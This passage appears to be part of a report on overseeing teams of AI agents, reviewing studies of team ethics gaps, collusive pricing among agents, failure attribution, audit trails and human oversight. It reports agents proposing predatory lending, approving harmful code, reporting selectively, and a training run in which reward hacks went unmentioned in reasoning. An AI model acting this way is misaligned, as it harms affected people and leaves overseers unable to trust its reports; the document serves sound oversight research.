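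They scored the programs on held-out data, using the share of misinformation or of missed sepsis cases for ethics, and views or cost for business. For the consulting proposals, a panel of seven AI models gave an ethics score and a business score, each from 1 to 7. The ethics rubric has eight headings adapted from Claude's constitution, the published principles Anthropic uses to train its models. For the business score, the graders act as a sceptical client and judge originality, savings and speed, among other things, as well as whether the proposal addresses the client's problem rather than an easier or more ethical one. An agent that refuses a harmful request is therefore bound to score badly on business, so part of the teams' greater "effectiveness" results from how it was measured.

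### How large the gap was

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics across the consulting tasks. Single agents refused more often, and refusals got nearly full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when only real proposals were counted.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans and had noticed that poorer and minority customers paid the most in fees. A single agent declined to target these customers and proposed products to improve customers' finances. It scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business on a scale from 0 to 1. A team of agents proposed to find customers through low-income postcodes and offer them automatic refinancing, with a compliance plan to reduce scrutiny from regulators. The team scored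 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business.

AI graders might reward cautious wording, so the researchers also had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals. The crowdworkers didn't know which system had written each proposal, and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. Like the AI graders, they scored single agents higher than teams. Their averages were 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. Only one person rated each proposal, so there is no measure of how much raters agreed.

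On the two programming tasks, the ethics gap was about 0.14 and 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, much smaller than the consulting gap of 0.48. The programming tasks are the better guide to research, where few requests are as dubious as the bank's but many involve a trade-off between a good score and a sound method. Even on these tasks, a model's good record when working alone was weak evidence of how a team of its copies would behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may not have the safety properties of its members.

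### Narrow assignments and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. The first is that dividing the task narrows what each worker thinks about. Consulting agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned to financial projections or web searches did only those tasks. On the news task, single agents mostly combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams almost always left the safeguards out. A constraint that the manager didn't write into an assignment tended to disappear, much as restrictions weakened in the handoff notes that Sun and colleagues studied.

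The second cause is that the agents who did object had little effect. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including them in discussions. In some teams, agents kept an unethical idea in the proposal and added caveats to it. A person who read only the final proposal would see the caveats but wouldn't learn that a team member had opposed the plan. Auditors should therefore look for workers whose messages went unanswered or who stopped getting assignments after raising a problem.

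One run on the news task failed in a way that could plausibly happen in research. One agent wrote documentation that listed minimising misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation at the top. Of the program's 50 recommendations, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. This looks more like an ordinary programming mistake than a decision to spread falsehoods, so the ethics score on these tasks partly measures competence. Either way, an overseer who relied on the documentation would have been misled about what the code did.

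Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, with flat, hierarchical and other structures. They found that structure had only a small effect on ethics, and that the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a larger one. The programming teams with two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, while a single agent scored about 0.95, so keeping a team small is unlikely to solve the problem.

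### Newer models

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with several other models. Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to Opus 4.1's. With Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on news. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no overall gap because its single agents also scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails.

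In the follow-up *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the suggestion from Opus 4.5's results that better training was solving the problem. They ran both programming tasks on Opus 4.1 and four newer models. Each team had one manager and eight coders, and at first no reviewers. The coders couldn't message each other. The safety score is the share of sepsis patients that the program treats in one task, and the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation in the other.

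| Model | Team's shortfall on sepsis (percentage points) | Team's shortfall on news (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An organisation therefore can't test its agent team on one project and assume the result applies to the next. On the consulting tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues again found a clear gap with Opus 4.1 and some gaps with Opus 4.7, but smaller ones with the other models. Results also differ between developers. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation made models from four of six developers more likely to carry out harmful requests, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 less likely to.

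A program that treats everybody gets full marks for safety, so a high safety score on sepsis doesn't mean that the program is good at diagnosis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a perfect program that treated just enough of them to meet the 95% target would cost $1,445 per patient, well above the $1,000 limit. The gap therefore measures how much more willing teams were to sacrifice patients' safety to the budget. A research manager faces a milder conflict when a deadline leaves little room for an extra control experiment.

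### Why reviewers didn't close the gap

The original programming team already used peer approval, but it failed. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without mentioning the inconsistency. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is responsible.

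Srinivasan and colleagues then tested three kinds of review more systematically: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everyone. They tested each with and without instructions to judge safety and the effect on the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap on either task. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't help enough either, nor did requiring coders to refer safety concerns to the manager.

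This is probably because reviewers approved one subtask at a time, while the harm became visible only when someone ran the whole program on real data. The researchers had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had run such a test, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. In teams without reviewers, some agent saw the harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs. Requiring coders to refer problems to the manager doesn't help if no coder has seen a problem.

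Agents that saw harm sometimes called it unavoidable, left it for someone else to fix, or ignored it. Once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the single agent's average lead on sepsis fell from 24 points to 4. On news it fell only from 12 to 10, so something else explains most of that gap. The sepsis figure needs some caution because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

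Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. In the other, the manager wrote down the system's safety requirements before dividing the work and shared them with every coder. The table shows the average gain over the plain team across the five models.

| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis (percentage points) | Gain on news (percentage points) |
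|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the consulting tasks, the researchers put an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, this alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's. Combining the lead with other changes was the most reliable approach, but on the news tasks it closed only about two-thirds of the gap, and the lead alone had almost no effect.

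In the 20-subtask project, the manager reviews worker reports one by one, as the manager did in the failed versions, so its approval of all 20 is weak evidence that the combined result is sound. A research version of the safety lead would rerun the whole analysis from the raw data, check it against requirements written before the work began, and correct any part of it. That could catch problems that appear only when the parts are combined. It wouldn't remove blind spots the lead shares with the other agents, and every agent in these teams ran on the same model.

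### Many agents making the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on larger groups. Agents that ran on the same model with similar instructions often made the same choice, even when they could have chosen almost anything. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

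Agents sometimes caused problems by making the same choices. Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In another experiment, agents competed for space in a job queue by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

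This behaviour parallels the correlated errors in the benchmark studies, and a research manager could misread the agreement in the same way. For example, 20 workers might all clean their data by the same questionable method. However, research workers get different assignments and background, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did. The examples also don't establish how often agents would converge on a research method. A cautious overseer could require some workers to use a different method and give more weight to agreement from those workers.

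Keeping agents apart doesn't guarantee that they will act independently. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents set prices as rival sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers had a profit motive that a reviewing agent normally lacks, so the result doesn't show that reviewers collude, but it is a reason not to assume that agents judge independently just because they run in separate conversations.

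### A decisive fact that one agent holds

Teams can also go wrong when agents know different things. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts known only to individual members favour the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend much more time on the shared facts and often miss the right answer. HiddenBench tests AI agents on 65 such tasks.

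In Anthropic's version, four agents discussed a decision between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the facts weren't too hard to interpret.

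This is partly good news for teams with a manager, because a manager that receives every relevant fact is in the same position as the single agent rather than the voting group. But a worker can't easily know that an odd result in its own data is decisive, and it may leave the result out of a short report. Even if the worker includes it, the manager may give it too little weight against 19 reports that point the other way. Anthropic describes both agents that never mention their fact and agents that don't press it against a consensus, but doesn't give separate rates for the two failures. The manager could ask each worker to list anything that conflicts with the expected conclusion, and an auditor could search the transcripts for results that never reached the final report.

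The tasks were short, and the designers made sure that at least one agent had each decisive fact. In research, a decisive fact may be one that no worker has looked for, as with the missing control experiment.

### An unreliable informant

Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which an agent trusts a source it should doubt. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

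As the scout lied more often, accuracy on the routing task stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better. In the commentary *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, an outside reader objects that one liar among four sources is an easy case and suggests testing 30 to 50 sources, some of which coordinate their false reports.

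For a research team, overlap between reports may matter more than the number of sources. The 20 workers in the earlier project each do a different subtask, so a false report may never contradict an honest one, and even an alert manager would have no contradiction to notice. An overseer could create some overlap by having the manager assign three subtasks twice, preferably to workers running on different models. This would cost another $1,650 in agent time.

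Anthropic notes that a manager that dismisses sources more readily will handle the lying scout better but will do worse with the lone worker who has the decisive fact. The manager therefore has to judge which source to doubt, which may require opening the files.

A warning also has to be specific enough to act on. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put a misbehaving agent into four-player teams for 720 rounds of a cooking game. How well a team coped depended less on detection alone than on whether a single message identified both the culprit and what was wrong. A real-time game is very different from research, but the same standard would suit a manager's report. The name of a worker and a file gives an overseer much more to check than "some results were inconsistent".

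### A chief agent and a separate arbiter

Naming one agent as the boss did little to improve the text-based fantasy games that teams of agents built in an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours and tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another prescribed which teams to form, and the third named a chief executive who assigned work to all the others. The games were bad in every case, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves.

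The choice of model made a bigger difference to how the agents worked together. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running on Opus 4.6, but few of these were accepted into the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

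This isn't strong evidence that managers are useless, because all the games were too poor for their quality to show a modest benefit from having a chief executive. Anthropic attributes the poor quality partly to the models' bad taste in games. The result is still a reason to give little weight to the title of manager. The safety lead in the sepsis experiments had a specific result to check and the authority to fix it, whereas the chief executive mainly handed out work. A manager also has to keep its assignments compatible, because agents that Anthropic gave incompatible goals often sabotaged each other's work.

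Another option is to separate the final judge from the team. To search 15 open-source programs for security flaws, Anthropic started 45 agents with identical instructions, a computer each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submitted flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside the assigned parts. Within the assigned parts, the two methods found about as many flaws per token.

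The much larger team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. With Opus 4.8, according to the outside commentary, the team found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with three in common. An arbiter can reject false findings, but it reviews only the flaws that agents submit. A person who trusts its verdicts still needs another way to find what the team overlooked, such as a second search that divides the work differently.

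The bug hunt is the closest of these experiments to research, because the agents worked on real programs without an answer key. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for the arbiter, so it is hard to know how many of the 266 flaws it judged correctly. The arbiter's job was also easier than a research manager's, because a reviewer can often confirm a security flaw by triggering it, while few research conclusions can be tested so directly.

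## Experiments on auditing: what the records reveal

Few research conclusions can be tested directly, so an auditor has to judge them partly by how the team reached them. In experiments, auditors do much better when they can see the records of the work. They still make many mistakes with full records, and even human experts often disagree about where a run went wrong.

### Four faults in an invented field

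In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can go from a research task to a finished paper without human help. The systems might have remembered published answers to a familiar research problem, so the researchers invented a new problem. It uses rows of coloured shapes, and each row is accepted or rejected according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The systems had to develop and test a method that learns the rule from examples.

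The researchers looked for four faults:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, against 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list 82% of the time.
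- **Training on the test data.** The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a perfect method would match only about 80% or 70% of them. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. Neither system had, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs. In five runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither.
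- **Misusing metrics.** The systems had two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers made one of them look worse on the test data. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in about 40% of its runs.
- **Selective reporting.** The researchers took five versions of a project, ranked by their training and validation results, and swapped the test scores so that the best version had the worst one. The swap shouldn't matter, because a researcher is supposed to choose a version before looking at its test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose the top version in 82% of trials before the swap and 32% after it. It never chose the bottom version before the swap, but did so 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory changed its choices in the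 same direction, but less.

These results show little sign of intent to deceive, and several of the faults look like shortcuts or quirks. The faults affect someone who relies on the paper in the same way whether or not they were intended.

### Why selective reporting doesn't show in the paper

Suppose a worker tests 20 variants of a method on 1,000 examples each, and none is truly better than the existing method, which is 70% accurate. Luck typically moves a score up or down by about 1.4 percentage points. If the variants' scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average.

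A paper that reports only this variant can be accurate in every sentence. Its code works, and anyone who reruns it on the same test data will get 72.7% again. The problem is that the paper leaves out the other 19 runs. An auditor needs the log of runs or new test data to discover this problem.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave these projects to an AI auditor that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

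| Fault | Auditor right with the paper alone | Auditor right with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on the test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor caught 32% of cases of selective reporting with only the paper and 67% with the logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code alongside any AI-generated paper.

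### The remaining 26%

With full records, the auditor missed 22% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The 26% error rate combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't measure the share of faults that logs can't reveal. A better auditor might find more faults in the same files.

The usefulness of such an auditor depends on how common faults are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 projects have one. With full records, the auditor would flag about 348 projects, of which only 78 would be faulty, so a person would have to check each flag. Its clean verdicts would be more useful, because only 3.3% of the projects it cleared would have a fault, compared with 10% of all projects. With the paper alone, 9.6% of the cleared projects would have a fault, so a clean verdict would be almost no evidence that a project was sound.

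Both the auditor and the systems it audited date from 2025, and current models could do better or worse at either job. The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The auditor knew which fault to look for. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. When the planted fault was training on the test data, they also edited the logs to match. An agent that wanted to hide a fault wouldn't leave such consistent evidence. The auditor received the logs and the code together, so the comparison doesn't establish how much each contributed.

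### Finding the step that caused a failure

An auditor who knows that a result is wrong still has to find out where the error came from. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this problem a definition and a benchmark, Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent teams. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if

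*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ^(*i*,*t*)) = 0

where τ^(*i*,*t*) is the same run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to fit. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. The researchers tested three AI methods, and the best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

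Later methods do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a method that, with Claude Opus 5, finds the exact step in 55% of failures by automatically designed teams and 29% of failures by the one team that people designed by hand. For the hand-designed team, the best of the three original methods found the step in only 9% of failures, but another method from 2025, A2P, had already reached 29% with the older GPT-4o. Opus 5 scored 46% and 22% just by reading the whole log at once, so better models probably account for part of the progress. *DeFA* (2026), which connects each step to its sources and later effects, reached 53% on Who&When with a different model, GLM-5.2.

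Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This establishes the cause of a failure much more firmly than an expert's opinion can. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step with the error in 91% of the benchmark's text runs, using a small program that ranks steps by their words and character patterns.

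That figure is a poor guide to real audits. The same method, when trained and tested on natural failures, found the faulty step in 27% of cases on one benchmark and 37% on another. When Duan and colleagues hid the content words of the planted errors, accuracy fell only to 87%, so the method may partly be recognising how planted errors are written. On agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found the faulty step in 49% of runs, no more often than always picking the last step would.

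Real research runs are also much longer than the seven or eight steps typical of Who&When Pro. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip read a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later check fixed a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the hotel price alone. The median run continued for 48 steps after the original error. The best method found the exact step 24% of the time and the responsible role 51% of the time, while always guessing the most common role for each type of task would have been right 40% of the time. All the methods in that comparison ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might do better.

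Human experts also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators labelled the same long run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations and models score badly because the benchmarks accept only one.

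The benchmarks also define the cause of a failure differently. Suppose a worker invents a figure and the manager checking it lets it through. Under Who&When and LongRCA Bench, the cause would normally be the worker's error, because it came first and nobody repaired it. Under TraceElephant (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*), the cause would be the manager's failure to catch the error, because the team could still have recovered until then. An auditor of a manager-led team should report both steps, since they call for different repairs.

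### Different tests blame different agents

An overseer may also want to know which agents matter most across many projects. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, found that the answer depends on how one asks. Their simplest measure changes one agent and compares the team's average score:

φ_*i* = score with agent *i* changed − score of the original team

More expensive measures, such as the Shapley value from game theory, average this difference over many combinations of changed agents.

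The researchers measured an agent's importance by removing it, asking an AI judge to imagine the team without it, giving it a different model, or improving its instructions. In teams with a manager, removal attributed most of the importance to a few agents, above all the manager, because the team can't run without one. Changing the model spread the importance more evenly. A high score under removal therefore shows that a manager is indispensable, but not that it caused the team's mistakes.

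Asking a judge to imagine the change takes far fewer resources than rerunning the team, but the predictions were unreliable. On planning tasks in Minecraft, they disagreed with real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judges predicted success where the smaller team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5-mini. If an AI auditor claims that a project would have succeeded without a particular worker, somebody should rerun the project before acting on the claim.

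The simple measure can also underrate agents that duplicate each other's work. On office tasks, two agents had the same role, so removing either one made little difference, and the measure gave both almost no importance. An overseer who assigns a subtask twice as a cross-check would have the same problem.

How valuable an agent looks also depends on the measure, and an agent that improves one score may lower another. In a team of medical agents, replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's ethics score by 6 percentage points.

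### What an audit trail has to hold

The work on failures gives some evidence about which records matter. TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs with each agent's full input and output, its tool results and the team's configuration. An AI auditor given all of this and the correct answer to the task found the decisive step 30% of the time. Its score fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, 23% without the information about the task and the team's setup, and 17% without either. Letting the auditor rerun parts of the work raised its score from 30% to 33%.

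The inputs matter because a worker's output alone may not show whether the worker made an error or followed a faulty instruction. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone. The best method on LongRCA Bench also looks up the worker's instruction before identifying where the error began.

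For a manager-led research team, the audit trail should therefore hold at least the following:

| Record | What an auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The plan, each revision of it, and every assignment with its exact instructions and background | Whether a worker introduced an error or inherited it, and whether a restriction got weaker along the way |
| Each agent's model and version, tools and permissions | What the agent could do, and whether it shared a model with its reviewer |
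| Every run, including failed and discarded ones, with its code, data and settings | How many attempts the team made before it reported a result |
| Worker reports, linked to the files they summarise | Whether a report matches the work |
| The manager's decision on each result, its reasons, and the files it opened first | Whether the manager checked the result, and which objections it dropped |
| Instructions, approvals and corrections from people | Which choices a person made, and what that person knew at the time |

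The audit trail has to keep the original outputs as well as the means to rerun the work, because an agent may act differently the second time. Software outside the agents should write as much of the trail as possible. TraceElephant did this with a program that sat between the agents and their models and copied every request and response, without changing the agents.

### Tracing one number

Suppose the final report of the 20-subtask project claims that a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 72.7%. With a complete trail, an auditor could check the second number like this:

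1. The sentence in the final report links to worker 14's report, which gives the same number and links to a results file.
2. The record for that file names the run that produced it, run 17, with its code, dataset version and random seed. The auditor repeats the run and gets 72.7%.
3. The auditor lists every run under worker 14's assignment. There are 20, and the other 19 scored between 67% and 72%.
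4. The assignment told the worker to find "the best configuration on the test set". The worker did so, and its report mentioned that it had tried 20 configurations. The manager's log shows that it accepted the result without opening the results of the other runs, and the final report doesn't mention them.
5. The auditor tests run 17's configuration on 1,000 new examples and gets 70.3%.

The number was correct and reproducible, but the claim that the method is better had no support. If the team had kept only the runs it used, the audit would have ended at the second step with what looked like a confirmation. Without the text of the assignment, the auditor would probably have blamed the worker for a mistake that began with the manager.

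The same example shows why linking each claim to its source isn't enough. Following the links back from the final report leads only to run 17, because nothing in the report came from the other 19 runs. To find those runs, the auditor had to start from the assignment and list everything done under it.

### Existing standards

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common way to record provenance. It describes entities (such as files), activities (such as runs) and agents (people, organisations or software), and the relations between them. In the example, the reported number *was derived from* the results file, which *was generated by* run 17, which *used* the dataset. The run *was associated with* worker 14, which *acted on behalf of* the manager. Extensions for AI agents, such as PROV-AGENT, add prompts, model calls and tool calls to the same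 graph.

PROV fits delegation well, but it only supplies a vocabulary. A PROV graph can show that a report came from a file even if the report misdescribes the file. The graph includes the discarded runs only if the team's software records them.

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for logging what software does as it runs. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether the information it normally carries is enough to explain a failure. They built 216 faulty runs in which a component chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, a tool updated that record, and a final check failed. They gave five current models either the full log of a run or only the parts that fit OpenTelemetry's general fields.

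With either version of the record, the models could almost always tell that a run had failed. With the full record, they found the exact step where the error began in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. With the OpenTelemetry version, no model found it in more than 0.5% of cases, and in 99% of their answers they pointed to the later step where the damage became visible.

Removing two kinds of content lowered scores the most. When Zhu and Pu removed what each component had decided, every model scored zero. The design partly guarantees this, because the runs come in pairs that look identical without that content. Removing the links that show what each reference pointed to lowered every model's score by 19 to 80 percentage points. OpenTelemetry can carry additional fields, so teams can keep using it if they add the decisions and their sources.

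Neither standard shows whether someone has edited the records afterwards. A tamper-evident log does, by means of a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes if the data does. Each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

*h*_*k* = Hash(entry_*k*, *h*_(*k*−1))

If someone alters a log entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Whoever controls the log could recompute them all, so someone outside the team should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. Checking the log against that copy can show whether earlier entries have changed since the copy was sent, but not whether they were true when an agent wrote them or whether a run was never logged.

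### Too much to read, and too private to share

Labelling the failures in Who&When took about 27 minutes per log, and the logs averaged 22 steps. At the same pace, a 156-step run would take more than three hours, and 20 such runs would take about 65 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $9,700, almost as much as the $11,000 of agent work in the 20-subtask project. Transcripts of 25 hours of work would probably be much longer than 156 steps. An auditor therefore has to start from the claims that matter and follow their links, as in the example, and check the rest with samples or AI monitors.

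AI readers can also have too much information. In Zhu and Pu's tests, four of the five models located the error at least as well when the record left out the tools' inputs and outputs and the changes they made. The full record drew some models toward later events. Teams should still store everything, because nobody knows in advance which details an auditor will need, but they can show the auditor a selection first.

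An AI auditor may also name a cause that the records can't establish. Zhu and Pu showed the five models records that fitted two origins equally well and told them to say when the evidence was insufficient, but two of the models named a single origin every time. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced such answers from 88% to 39% for GPT-5.5 and from 13% to zero for Claude Opus 5, but it didn't help the other two.

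Privacy is harder to reconcile with auditing because the most useful fields are often the most sensitive. A worker's input may contain patient records, unpublished data or a password. Zhu and Pu also tested records with all such content blanked out. The five models never found the decisive step in TraceElephant's natural failures using these records, but found it 10% to 24% of the time when the content was included. A better approach is to keep the full record under restricted access and give a redacted copy to people who only need to know whether a run failed. Passwords should stay out of both. The law partly determines how long a team must keep its logs.

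### Records that the agents write themselves

Some of the most informative records are written by the agents under audit. These include a manager's reason for dropping a result and a worker's summary of a failed run, which an auditor can compare with the commands and files. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer, is harder to check. It often seems to show directly how the model decided, and models sometimes write openly there about a shortcut that they don't mention in their reports.

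Training can make this reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run involved reward hacking, where a model raises its measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, and features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

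If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the model's written reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode in explaining why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The result comes from one small run, so it doesn't indicate how often current research agents leave out their shortcuts. Some models may also be able to leave them out without such training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at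 controlling what they write in their reasoning.

An auditor should still read the reasoning, because an admission in it is a good reason to open the files. A transcript with no admission is much weaker evidence that nothing happened. In the worked example, the manager could have written that it had "reviewed all 20 runs", and only the log of the files it opened would have shown that it hadn't.

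## Studies of people who oversee agents

A log of the files a manager opened can expose a false claim of review, but only if somebody reads the log and notices the mismatch. The cost rule for checkpoints assumed that a human reviewer catches 70% of the flaws that reach them. In most experiments reviewers caught a smaller share, and they were often confident in work whose flaws they had missed. In nearly all of these experiments people oversaw a single agent, so the results are only indirect evidence about teams.

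### Before, during and after the work

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do routine lab work. They divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards. All three require the person to know what the agent can do, see what it did and have some control over it. Passi and Singh argue that the products they observed offer plenty of ways to intervene, such as pause buttons, but much less help in deciding when to use them.

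The laboratory's best example of auditing involved videos of fruit flies near a small light. An agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off by averaging the values for each fly and then averaging across flies. It produced a tidy file with numbers inside the accepted range, which would have passed a check of the output alone. When the scientists reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

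Auditing is difficult because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents with an orchestrator, was asked which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To produce the two names, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Another task was to classify a fly's leg as planted or swinging, and the lead researcher monitored this work with a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their traces on the plot don't, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can miss a common error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame without breaking the code or making the plot look implausible.

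Steering an agent meant deciding how much of the method to put in its instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to work out the method itself and sometimes got it wrong. Detailed instructions took work to write and could, in the project supervisor's words, "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent's success was weak evidence of its ability. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but used more tokens with detailed ones. A research manager writing 20 assignments has to make this choice for each one, and the person who briefs the manager makes it once, with larger consequences.

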